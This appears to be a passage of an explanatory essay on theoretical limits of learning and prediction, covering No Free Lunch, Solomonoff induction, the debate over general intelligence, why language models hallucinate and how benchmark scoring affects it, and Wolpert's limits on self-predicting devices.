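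The count covers only inputs the learner has not seen. David Wolpert, who proved a well-known version of the theorem in 1996, explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that the ability to reproduce the training data is usually of little interest and could make results misleading. Suzuki and colleagues' memorising model avoids the limit because most of the questions users ask it are already in its training data.

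### Why experience and evolution are not a way out

Learning from experience to expect simple rules also requires prior assumptions. Suppose a learner already knows every value of a thousand functions on the 19 numbers. There are 19¹⁹ possible functions, about 2 × 10²⁴. If they are numbered, the series of problems is itself a function, from each problem's place in the series to the number of the function that came up there, so the same counting argument applies. Even if the first thousand functions were all straight lines, the possible series that begin this way divide equally among all 19¹⁹ possibilities for the next function.

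Ebtekar and colleagues apply this reasoning to evolution with a toy model. In an infinite population, each creature is born with a fixed function on the 19 numbers. Every day a number x comes up, and only the creatures whose function gives x survive. The numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If all functions were equally common at the start, one creature in 19 survives the first day, and one in 19 of those still alive survives the fourth. The survivors are no better than chance at anything new, even though selection has removed the creatures that failed.

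A slight initial preference is enough to change this. Suppose that one creature in a thousand computes f₁, while the rest are spread evenly over all functions. About 5 percent of the population survives the first day. After the third day, creatures that compute f₁ make up 87 percent of the survivors, and 88 percent of the creatures still alive then survive the fourth day. Selection strengthened the preference for f₁ but could not have produced it from an even start.

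Biological evolution probably started with a bias toward simple functions. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that molecules combining at random form simple circuits more often than complicated ones, so the functions that simple circuits can compute were more common from the beginning. This bias came from physics and chemistry, so life did not have to learn it.

### A structured world

The theorem's average gives every function equal weight, and almost all functions have no pattern. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, express this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of a string's shortest description. At most about one bit string in 500 has a description ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. A dataset drawn uniformly at random from all possible datasets is therefore almost certainly noise, which nobody can learn to predict.

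Unlike random labels, the labels in real datasets can often be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks to predict the labels in image and tabular datasets, then used the predictions to write the labels in a shorter code. For most of the datasets, the code and the network together took up much less space than the plain list of labels. Such compression would have been practically impossible with random labels.

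Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, into images with one pixel per column. They then trained networks designed for photographs on these images. The design of such networks assumes that neighbouring pixels are related, which makes no sense for the columns of a table, but the networks still predicted well. Goldblum and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards simple solutions, which they say is useful in many fields.

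They conclude that the No Free Lunch theorems should "play no part" in debates about how to build models. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) also rejects the theorems' assumption, because the world is "massively structured". This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the average that machine learning cannot work, but it doesn't remove the need for a prior assumption. The evidence that the world is structured comes from past data, and the counting argument applies to past data too. Ebtekar and colleagues also ask what the simplicity of the data is supposed to be relative to. Taking the world's structure for granted is fine for engineering, but it leaves the explanation of why learning works incomplete.

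### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a very general prior assumption, which researchers now call Solomonoff induction. To predict a sequence of zeros and ones, it works as follows:

1. Take every program for some fixed universal computer.
2. Give a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), which is the probability of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit.
3. Discard every program whose output contradicts the digits seen so far.
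4. Compare the total weight of the remaining programs that output 0 next with the total weight of those that output 1.

*Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, gives the formula

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

for the total weight of the programs whose output on the computer U begins with x. The sum doesn't count a program again with irrelevant bits added at the end. The predicted probability that a 1 comes next is M(x1)/M(x).

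Suppose the sequence so far is 01010101 and only two programs fit it. One has 10 bits and repeats 01 forever. The other has 16 bits, repeats 01 four times and then prints only ones. The shorter program has 2⁶ = 64 times the weight of the longer, so the probability that the next digit is 0 is 64/65, or about 98 percent. If the next digit is 1, the shorter program no longer fits, and the method predicts ones from then on.

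The method's main guarantee concerns log loss, a standard measure of how bad a forecast was. If a forecaster gave probability P to the digit that occurred, the loss is log₂(1/P). A forecast of 50 percent costs 1 bit, a forecast of 25 percent costs 2 bits, and a correct forecast made with certainty costs nothing. The total loss on a sequence depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to the whole sequence. Solomonoff induction includes every program's forecasts with some weight w, so it gives any sequence at least w times the probability that the program gives it. Therefore

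$$\text{loss of the mixture} - \text{loss of the program} \;\le\; \log_2 \frac{1}{w}.$$

For a program of 1,000 bits, the difference is at most 1,000 bits in total, even over a trillion digits. This doesn't contradict the No Free Lunch theorem, because the bound only shows that Solomonoff induction does nearly as well as each program, and all the programs may do badly. If all functions count equally, Solomonoff induction also does no better than chance.

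### What a rival must already know

A difference of a few million bits could still matter. A weather model contains a lot of code and measured data, and Solomonoff induction might need years of observations to predict as well. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore let the method start from everything the observer already has, which they call the information vantage point. They represent it by a string q that every program can read. For example, q could be the contents of a computer's disks and the World Wide Web.

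The length of the program an observer needs to produce something measures how hard it is to reach from what the observer already has. An observer who starts with nothing needs a long program to produce the text of *Hamlet*. One with an internet connection needs a short download command, and one who knows the play by heart needs only its title.

Let p be the code of a rival predictor and x the data. Apart from a small constant, the main theorem is

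$$L(M^q, x) - L(p, x) \;\le\; I^q(p : x),$$

where L is total log loss and M^q is Solomonoff induction with access to q. The right-hand side is the information about x that p contains and q does not. It equals the number of bits by which the loss of Solomonoff induction would fall if it could read p as well as q.

If Solomonoff induction could read the rival's program p, one of its own short programs would run p, so it would do about as well as the rival. The rival's lead therefore cannot exceed the improvement that Solomonoff induction would get from reading p. For example, if x is a record of 1,000 coin tosses, a program with that record built in has a lead of about 1,000 bits and contains 1,000 bits of information about x. A program with a million unrelated random bits built in has no such lead.

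People can't create this kind of information by being ingenious. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that if a program of r bits writes p, with access to q and random numbers, then p contains on average at most about r bits of information about x that q lacks. Random typing would produce the program's r bits with probability 2^(−r), so the mixture already gives at least that weight to everything the program might write. Ebtekar and colleagues also assume that a program could reproduce any physical process, including an engineer's thinking. If so, the engineer cannot expect to design a predictor that does much better than Solomonoff induction from her own vantage point.

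The justification is now that no method available to the observer would do much better, so it no longer depends on the world being simple. This also gives a reason to prefer f₁ to f₂ in the example with 19 numbers. Anybody could have proposed f₁ after seeing only f(4) = 4, but picking out f₂ takes as much information as all three observations provide.

The theorem applies only to log loss, which allows a predictor to hedge. If the score is the number of wrong guesses, there is a sequence on which Solomonoff induction gets every digit wrong, while either always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 is right at least half the time. No program can generate this sequence, and Ebtekar and colleagues doubt it would arise naturally.

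### A method that no program can carry out

Legg used a diagonal argument to show that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had used a similar argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a universal logic of induction (Sterkenburg, 2026, *Solomonoff induction*). Solomonoff induction eventually predicts every computable sequence correctly, so it cannot be computable.

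A program can calculate better and better approximations to Solomonoff's universal predictor but, because of the halting problem, cannot determine how close the latest one is. Sterkenburg objects that a forecaster has to stop calculating at some point. If a program determines when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, so there is a computable sequence it never learns.

Approximations are also extremely slow. Ebtekar and colleagues describe one that runs all programs side by side and gives each a share of the time equal to its weight. A 100-bit program would take about 10³⁰ times as long as it would alone.

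### Simple in which language?

Switching programming languages changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number may be larger than the lengths of the programs being compared. In a language with a one-letter command for f₂ and no short way to write f₁, a learner that prefers short programs would predict 9 for f(0).

Sterkenburg takes the objection further. Any set of probabilities corresponds to a code that gives shorter descriptions to likelier outcomes, so any predictor favours simplicity in some sense. For any computable predictor, one can also construct a universal computer on which it counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, so the advice to approximate Solomonoff induction doesn't rule out any computable predictor.

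Defenders of Solomonoff prediction reply that predictions based on different languages converge as data accumulate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that this is true of the exact method, but that computable approximations may never converge. Defenders who turn to approximations because the exact method is incomputable therefore can't rely on convergence to answer the objection about the choice of language.

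Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, proposes basing the choice on physics, by measuring a message's complexity by the volume of the machine that produces it. Ebtekar and colleagues instead include every language the observer knows in the vantage point, so that a program can use any of them by adding a short reference. This removes most of the arbitrariness for a single observer. But observers with different vantage points may still draw different conclusions from the same data, and the theory doesn't determine which conclusion is right.

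### Do today's networks work this way?

Ebtekar and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that current AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. Some of it comes from untrained networks. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) examined which yes-or-no functions a network computes when its weights are set at random. According to Sterkenburg's summary, the probability of a function fell exponentially with its complexity, measured by a standard compression method. Goldblum and colleagues found that GPT-2 with random weights also tended to produce repetitive sequences.

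Training seems to strengthen the preference for simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues tested versions of GPT-3 on number sequences generated by short arithmetic formulas. The models assigned exponentially lower probability to a sequence as its shortest formula grew longer, and the larger versions favoured simple sequences more strongly. In another experiment that Ebtekar and colleagues describe, researchers trained a network on the output of random programs, and it learned to approximate Solomonoff induction on new sequences. The training data alone cannot explain this success because, by the counting argument, they are compatible with any behaviour on unseen sequences.

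The experiments show a preference for some kinds of simplicity, but Solomonoff induction favours every pattern that a short program can produce. A very short program can compute parity, yet the small transformers tested by Kraus and colleagues did not extend it to longer strings when they used an ordinary chain of thought. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer cannot run many simple algorithms because it performs limited computation on each input. Sterkenburg recommends finding out which bias a network has and which data that bias suits, without treating it as a substitute for a universal one.

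### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025 two well-known AI researchers argued in public about whether any intelligence is general, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. In his view, human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. For example, he said, people play chess badly compared with computers because they lack the memory to search through enough moves.

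Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general with universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter define universal intelligence as acting well across all computable environments. Hassabis meant by a general system one that could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He regards brains and today's large AI models as approximations of such a system. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns from, because of No Free Lunch. But he found it remarkable that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess, science and airliners.

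Hassabis's definition conflates running a program with learning one. A universal computer can run any program it is given. But by Putnam's argument, no computable learner can learn every computable sequence from observations, even with unlimited time, memory and data. LeCun's chess example concerns memory and search speed, so it doesn't show a lack of generality in learning.

LeCun has since described real intelligence as the ability to solve new problems without prior training, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. A system with no training on a problem has to rely on assumptions from elsewhere, so on this view those assumptions, called inductive bias, are central to intelligence.

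### Does No Free Lunch favour specialists?

LeCun developed his position with three colleagues in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that researchers should give up artificial general intelligence as a goal. They propose instead a system that can learn to outperform people at any human task and to do useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure its progress by how fast it learns. They expect specialised systems to achieve this, and write that the AI that folds proteins "should not be the AI that folds our laundry".

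In reply to Hassabis, they observe that a brain with finite time and memory can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. That is true of every finite system, and almost all the missing functions are patternless. For yes-or-no questions about inputs of 300 bits, a typical function has no description much shorter than a table of 2³⁰⁰ answers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. People cannot represent such functions, but that hardly makes them specialists.

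Goldfeder and colleagues use the No Free Lunch theorem to argue against any definition of general intelligence that covers every computable task. The theorem rules out a learner that is best at every possible problem, but Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't require one, because it adds up rewards over all environments and gives simpler ones more weight. Goldfeder and colleagues separately reject that definition because no system with finite resources could do well in so many environments.

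They use the theorem again to argue that specialised systems will win, but it does not support that conclusion. Averaged over all functions, a specialist does exactly as well as a generalist. Proteins and laundry are both highly structured, and the theorem does not rule out a single learner with assumptions that suit both.

The bound for mixtures limits how much a generalist can lose when its subject isn't specified in advance. A system that gives equal weight to a thousand specialised predictors has a total log loss at most 10 bits higher than the best of them, because log₂ 1,000 is about 10. With a million predictors, the difference is at most 20 bits. Choosing a single model also takes little data. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone picks the best of 100 million models using 20,000 test examples, its error rate on new data will almost certainly be less than 3.4 percentage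 points above its error rate on those examples.

The mixture has to run all thousand predictors, however, so it needs far more computation. Goldfeder and colleagues have a stronger argument here, which doesn't depend on No Free Lunch. They argue that a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, but this assumes equal shares. Shares of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on would give every task some energy, and tasks with a common structure can share much of the work. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several such tasks can help, but cite evidence that training on several tasks can do harm when they compete for the same capacity. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks and the network.

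Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict protein structures. Goldblum and colleagues point to the opposite trend, in which transformers have taken over many tasks that used to need their own designs. Both observations are compatible with a large system that contains specialised parts. Goldfeder and colleagues expect a generalist to fall short of a protein specialist unless it develops such parts, for example by sending different questions to different parts of the network, so their argument allows that a single AI could both predict protein structures and fold laundry.

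## Errors about facts the data barely shows

Birthdays follow almost no pattern, unlike protein structures or laundry, so someone who knows a million people's birthdays still can't work out a stranger's. The No Free Lunch theorems give every possible answer equal weight, which is unrealistic for most subjects but close to the truth for facts like these. Language models tend to answer questions about such facts anyway. When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai, and requested a date only if the model knew it, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because he was born in autumn.

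Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain hallucination statistically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Unlike the diagonal argument that hallucination is inevitable, their explanation predicts how often a model will err and applies to questions people actually ask.

### From writing statements to judging them

The proof connects two tasks, writing valid statements and judging whether a given statement is valid. Let E be the set of plausible but false statements, and |E| the number of statements in it. In the judging task, a statement is equally likely to be a valid one from the training text or a random member of E, and the goal is to determine which it is. A language model assigns every statement a probability, so it can be used for this task. It classifies a statement as valid if the statement's probability is above 1/|E|, and as false otherwise.

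Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that judges badly must also write falsehoods:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

Here err is the probability that the model writes a false statement, and err_iiv is the share of statements it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The ratio of valid statements to false ones, |V|/|E|, is small when a question has many wrong answers and few right ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, as the difference between the total probability it gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the training text.

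A judge can err by accepting a false statement or by rejecting a valid one. The judge sees any particular false statement with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model writes an accepted one with probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes such statements more than twice as often as the judge misjudges them. For the second kind of error, suppose the rejected valid statements make up 30 percent of the training text, and therefore 15 percent of what the judge sees. A calibrated model also gives 30 percent of its probability to rejected statements. Each of these has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones account for very little of the 30 percent, at most |V|/|E| in total, and the rest must go to false statements.

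Now suppose the model has to complete sentences about the birthdays of people whom its training text happened to leave out. Each person has 365 possible birthdays, of which 364 are wrong, and the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so as a judge the model rejects everything. It is wrong about every valid statement, which is half of what it sees, so err_iiv is 1/2. There are two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". Since the model accepts nothing, δ is zero, and the bound is

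$$\text{err} \ge 2\cdot\tfrac12 - \tfrac{2}{364} - 0 \approx 99.5\%.$$

The actual error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7 percent.

A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. But if the training text gives dates in sentences of this kind, that model has a calibration error (δ) of 1, and the bound doesn't require it to make any errors. A calibrated model must therefore state dates about as often as the text does. Adding more admissions of ignorance to the text doesn't solve the problem, because they record gaps in the writers' knowledge rather than the model's.

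Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero. If a network gave the accepted statements too much probability, scaling those probabilities down by the same factor would reduce the training error, so training would not leave a flexible enough network in that state. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after learning to predict text, and less so after the training that turned it into an assistant.

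### Facts that occur only once

Forecasting these errors requires an estimate of how often questions will concern facts missing from the training data. Alan Turing found that the share of training examples whose fact occurs exactly once provides a good estimate. If any one of the examples had come last, it would have been new only if its fact occurred nowhere else in the data, so the share of such examples approximates the chance that the next example will be about something new. If ten sentences give Einstein's birthday five times, Marie Curie's three times and two other people's once each, the estimate is 2/10, or 20 percent.

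Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, sr. They prove that, for facts without any pattern, a model trained on N examples will with at least 99 percent probability satisfy

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta ,$$

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c. With a singleton rate of 20 percent, 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8 percent, because the third term is still large. With 100 million examples, the guarantee rises to 18 percent. They also describe a calibrated method whose error rate would be at most about 20.1 percent in that case, so the bound is close to the best possible.

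The facts that occur once are used only to estimate how many facts are missing from the data. A model may have memorised them all, and the unavoidable errors are about the facts it never saw.

Country capitals have a singleton rate of practically zero, and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles fit this pattern less well. Authors, journals and libraries repeat them, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, suggests that a neural network is simply a less reliable store of titles than a database. The bound is only a minimum, so models can make many more errors for other reasons.

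### Which systems the bound covers

The once-seen-fact bound has these premises:

- The answers have no pattern. Each is a random choice, independent of all the others.
- Users' questions come from the same distribution as the training examples.
- The model is calibrated.
- The model answers about as often as the training text does, which follows from calibration.

None of the premises involves the transformer or even next-word prediction. Kalai and colleagues expect even higher error rates if the second premise fails, but this depends on how it fails. For example, if users mostly ask about famous people, the error rate will be lower.

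A person, a looped network and AIXI would each have one chance in 365 of guessing a stranger's birthday, because nothing they have observed bears on it. This limit on knowledge applies to every system, but a system can avoid stating a falsehood by declining to answer, as a person asked for a stranger's birthday normally would. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a calculator combined with a database of questions and answers, which never hallucinates because it replies "I don't know" to anything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training.

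Other errors do depend on a model's design. Some older language models predicted each word from only the previous two. For such a model, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" give the same input, "out of", so it cannot distinguish the sentence that needs "her mind" from the one that needs "his mind". If the two openings are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", which it receives as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which writes a chain of thought, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

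### Why models keep guessing

Developers train base models further, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests work against this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave credit only for correct answers and nothing for "I don't know". If asked for a thousand birthdays it doesn't know, a model that guesses would get about three right and about 997 wrong. A model that says "I don't know" each time would get none right and rank lower.

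"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the rule in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above t. For t = 75 percent, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 80 percent sure can expect to gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 70 percent sure can expect to lose 0.2. Some school and university entrance examinations have long used similar penalties.

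The 2026 paper tested how scoring affects a simple method for reducing hallucination. A model answers each question twice, independently, then compares the two answers and replies "I don't know" if they disagree. Two random birthdays agree only once in 365 times, so the check catches nearly all pure guesses, although it misses a falsehood that the model repeats consistently. Kalai and colleagues tried it with four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Their published scores imply these shares of correct and wrong answers, to within about a percentage point:

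| Model | Correct without check | Wrong without check | Correct with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also removed some correct answers from every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested, including zero, where the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

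Stating the rule helped even without the check. With a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But without the check, all four models were still too confident when told the penalty was 3 or 9 points. They scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. The experiment changed only the prompts and the procedure for answering, so it doesn't show how well models would abstain if developers trained them with such penalties.

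Searching the web or a database helps differently, by supplying the missing fact. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucination, but they didn't measure the effect themselves. They add that a test with no penalty for wrong answers still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing, and that searching doesn't help a model count letters. A search also can't find a birthday that nobody has published. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, therefore predicts that accuracy will never reach 100 percent, but says hallucination isn't inevitable because a model can abstain.

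### Four demands on an answer

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for a limit in how a model combines what it already knows, so the argument would apply even to a model that had learned perfectly. It treats the model's components, such as its attention heads, as bidders in an auction. Each has some knowledge and tries to influence the answer. Karpowicz would like the process to meet four demands:

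- Every component reports its knowledge truthfully.
- The answer contains no more confidence than the components supplied.
- Every relevant component takes part.
- The answer is the best that the available knowledge allows.

The first proof relies on a 1977 theorem by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont about auctions and similar procedures. Roughly, if a procedure makes honesty the best policy for every participant and always selects the best outcome, the payments between participants can't always add up to zero. Karpowicz interprets the imbalance as confidence that no component supplied. The proof assumes that the components' knowledge is statistically independent, that the value each assigns to an answer depends only on its own knowledge, and that they all compete over at least one relevant fact they share. Without this competition, the demands no longer conflict.

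A second proof drops the independence assumption and has components report probabilities. It uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that the log loss of an average forecast is never higher than the average of the separate losses. Suppose two components give the correct next token probabilities of 90 and 10 percent. The model averages them to 50 percent, for a loss of 1 bit, while the components' losses average about 1.74 bits. Karpowicz calls this kind of gap excess confidence, and it vanishes if the components agree. In the example, the gap only means that averaging the forecasts gave the correct token a higher probability than the separate losses would suggest.

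Karpowicz acknowledges that excess confidence doesn't make an answer false. A third proof, for transformers, shows a gap no matter how the network is divided into components, but the size of the gap changes with the division even though the output stays the same. The independence assumption is also doubtful for attention heads, which learn together and read from the same residual stream. Karpowicz did not test the theorems on real models.

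The paper's opening example shows how much depends on the fourth demand. A model has information that two countries were negotiating a trade agreement, but not about the outcome, and it could report exactly that. Karpowicz counts this reply as a sacrifice because users may find it less satisfying than an invented agreement. Anyone who considers it the best possible answer has no reason to see a conflict in this case. The first proof could in principle apply to a committee of people as well as to a network, but only if the committee's members meet the same conditions.

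### If a few errors are acceptable

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, ask what a system gains if it may make errors forever, but only at a limited rate. They use a model of learning that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed in 2024, in which a "language" is any infinite set of strings. An opponent secretly picks one language from a collection that the learner knows, and reveals its strings one by one. After each string, the learner must produce an unrevealed string from the same language.

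The learner can often give a new member of the language without knowing which language it is. Suppose each language is the set of multiples of some positive whole number, and the opponent has shown 12 and 18. The language could be the multiples of 1, 2, 3 or 6, but the learner can safely answer 24 because it belongs to all four. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for any countable collection, meaning one whose languages could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some learner makes only finitely many errors.

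Panigrahi and colleagues study larger collections. They define the hallucination rate as the long-run share of steps at which the output is wrong. A rate of zero still allows infinitely many errors, provided they become ever rarer. Their first theorem shows that there is a collection that some learner can handle at rate zero but none can handle with finitely many errors. Learners can handle still more collections if higher rates are allowed. For example, there is a collection on which some learner keeps its rate to 10 percent, but no learner can guarantee 9 percent.

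For some collections, no learner can guarantee an error rate below 100 percent. For every learner, the opponent can choose a language and an order of examples that keep the learner from ever producing a correct string. The language may differ from one learner to the next.

A learner can also keep its error rate low by repeating a few safe strings. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore prove a similar hierarchy of rates for learners that may not repeat themselves, and measure how much of the language the learner eventually produces. For one collection of languages, a learner can stop making errors after a finite time but will produce only a vanishing share of the language, and allowing more errors doesn't let any learner guarantee a larger share.

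These theorems cover every learner that sees only correct examples and must always produce something, including learners whose method no program could carry out. But the collections of languages in these theorems must be uncountable. Since there are only countably many finite descriptions, any such collection includes languages that no text or program could specify. If every language in a collection has a finite description, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem applies and a learner need make only finitely many errors, although the theorem gives no general limit on how long the learner may take to stop making them.

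## Limits on any physical system inside the world it reasons about

A learner in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model has no effect on the language it is learning, and its calculations use no resources. A real system is part of the world it reasons about, and its answers are events in that world, so a question about the world can be a question about the answer itself. A real system also runs on matter and energy, and physics limits how much computation they can support.

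### Inference devices

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, looked for limits that would hold under any laws of physics. He started by noting that observing, predicting and remembering all involve setting up a device to answer a yes-or-no question about the world and later getting its answer. He calls anything that fits this description an inference device. Examples include a telescope together with the astronomer who reads it, a computer that forecasts the weather, and a brain trying to recall where the keys are.

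Formally, U is the set of all possible histories of the universe, each covering all of space and time. An inference device is a pair of functions, X and Y, on this set. X(u) is the device's setup in history u, including the question it has to answer. Y(u) is its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no, and each answer has to occur in at least one history. A fact about the world, such as the state of the sky over Greenwich at noon, is also a function of the history, Γ(u). The device infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a setup x such that

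$$Y(u) = 1 \ \text{ exactly when }\ \Gamma(u) = \gamma, \quad\text{for every history } u \text{ with } X(u) = x .$$

A weather computer therefore infers the noon sky if one of its setups always gives the right answer to "Will it be cloudy?" and another always gives the right answer to "Will it be clear?". This definition is easy to meet. In an example from *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017), a setup counts as answering a question correctly merely because it occurs in only one history, where the answer happens to be right. A device that doesn't meet this definition wouldn't meet a stricter one either.

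### Asking a predictor about its next answer

Now let Γ be the device's own answer, Y. One question about Γ is whether the answer is no. To answer correctly, the device would need a setup in which Y is 1 exactly when Y is −1, which is impossible. For example, suppose somebody asks a predictor, "Will your next answer be no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong because its answer was not no. If it answers no, it is also wrong, because its answer was no and it should have said yes.

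The question need not mention the predictor. Suppose the universe is deterministic both forwards and backwards in time, and the predictor answers at eleven o'clock. Let H be the set of all states the universe could be in at noon if the predictor's display shows "yes" at eleven. The question "Will the universe be outside H at noon?" is about noon, but the correct answer is yes exactly when the display shows "no" at eleven, so the predictor will get it wrong however long it has to calculate.

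In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the whole future from them. Wolpert concludes that, in a limited sense, Laplace was wrong, because even a deterministic universe could not contain an intellect that reliably predicted everything about it. Adding a second predictor for the questions the first can't answer doesn't help, because the two predictors and a rule for choosing between them form a single device, which has a new question it can't answer.

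Wolpert's proof is another diagonal argument, but it covers more than Turing's halting theorem, which is about programs, because it assumes nothing about how the device arrives at its answer. It would apply to a machine that could solve the halting problem or send signals faster than light, and to AIXI if somebody could build it. The proof requires only that the device's answers are part of the world and that it always answers yes or no, so it doesn't depend on chaos, quantum uncertainty or an infinite universe.

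*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) describes a laboratory control system with a module that predicts which bit an experiment will record. If the system uses the prediction to make the experiment record the other bit, the prediction is wrong. The experiment runs on quantum hardware, but the paper attributes the failure to self-reference rather than quantum randomness.

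People making a decision face a related limit. Someone still deciding whether to catch the evening train to Paris can't in general already know where she will wake up tomorrow, because that would tell her what she decides. *How do we Observe Relational Observables?* (2024) derives this limit from the philosopher Jenann Ismael's account of systems that act in the world they represent.

### Two devices that predict each other

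Suppose Alice and Bob are two inference devices, and any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. If Alice can infer Bob's answer, she has one setup in which her answer always equals his and another in which it is always the opposite. If Bob can infer Alice's answer, he has two such setups as well. Now suppose Alice is asked, "Is Bob's answer yes?" while Bob is asked, "Is Alice's answer no?" If both answer correctly, Alice's answer equals Bob's, and Bob's is the opposite of Alice's. These can't both be true, so at least one device can't reliably infer the other's answer.

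Wolpert also defines a stronger relation, modelled on a universal computer that can run any other computer's programs. Alice strongly infers Bob if she can bring about any of Bob's setups and correctly answer any yes-or-no question about the answer he then gives. No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if their setups are not independent. For each of Bob's setups, Alice needs two different setups that produce it, one in which her answer matches his and one in which it is the opposite. Bob therefore has no setup that determines Alice's, but he would need one to strongly infer her.

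It follows that a universe can contain at most one universal device, meaning one that strongly infers all the others and infers every other fact under consideration. Wolpert jokingly calls a version of this a "monotheism theorem". In his abstract, he says more loosely that no universe can contain more than one strong inference device. But the theorem allows several devices that each strongly infer weaker ones, as long as no two strongly infer each other.

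### How little this excludes

Every device gets some question wrong, but that question can differ from device to device, and for any single fact about the world, there could be a device that infers it. Wolpert notes that the limits are often irrelevant because people usually want a device to answer particular questions. The theorem doesn't rule out a computer that predicts tides or eclipses perfectly. A second device may be able to predict the first one's next answer, provided that the first doesn't react to the prediction. A device that may reply "I don't know" avoids the contradiction, much as a checker that may decline to answer does with the halting problem.

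A prediction can also take account of its own effects. Some earlier writers denied this, but Wolpert cites control engineering as refuting them. For example, a traffic service could look for a forecast that will still be right after drivers read it and change their routes. The contradiction arises only if some part of the world reliably does the opposite of what is predicted.

Accepting a small chance of error almost removes the ban on mutual prediction. Wolpert measures accuracy on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than chance. He constructs two devices whose setups can occur in any combination and whose accuracy about each other is as close to 1 as one likes. The combinations that cause errors are possible but very rare. But if each device has two equally likely setups and the setups are statistically independent, the product of the two accuracies is at most 1/4.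 Both devices can reach an accuracy of 1/2, for instance, if each is always right about one of its two questions and right half the time about the other.

Agents that predict in probabilities can include themselves in their predictions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adapts AIXI so that an agent predicts its own actions along with its environment. The agents' predictions of one another are consistent if their initial assumptions satisfy a "grain of truth" condition, which roughly means that each agent gives some weight to the way the others really behave. This doesn't contradict Wolpert's theorems, which concern answers that are guaranteed to be right.

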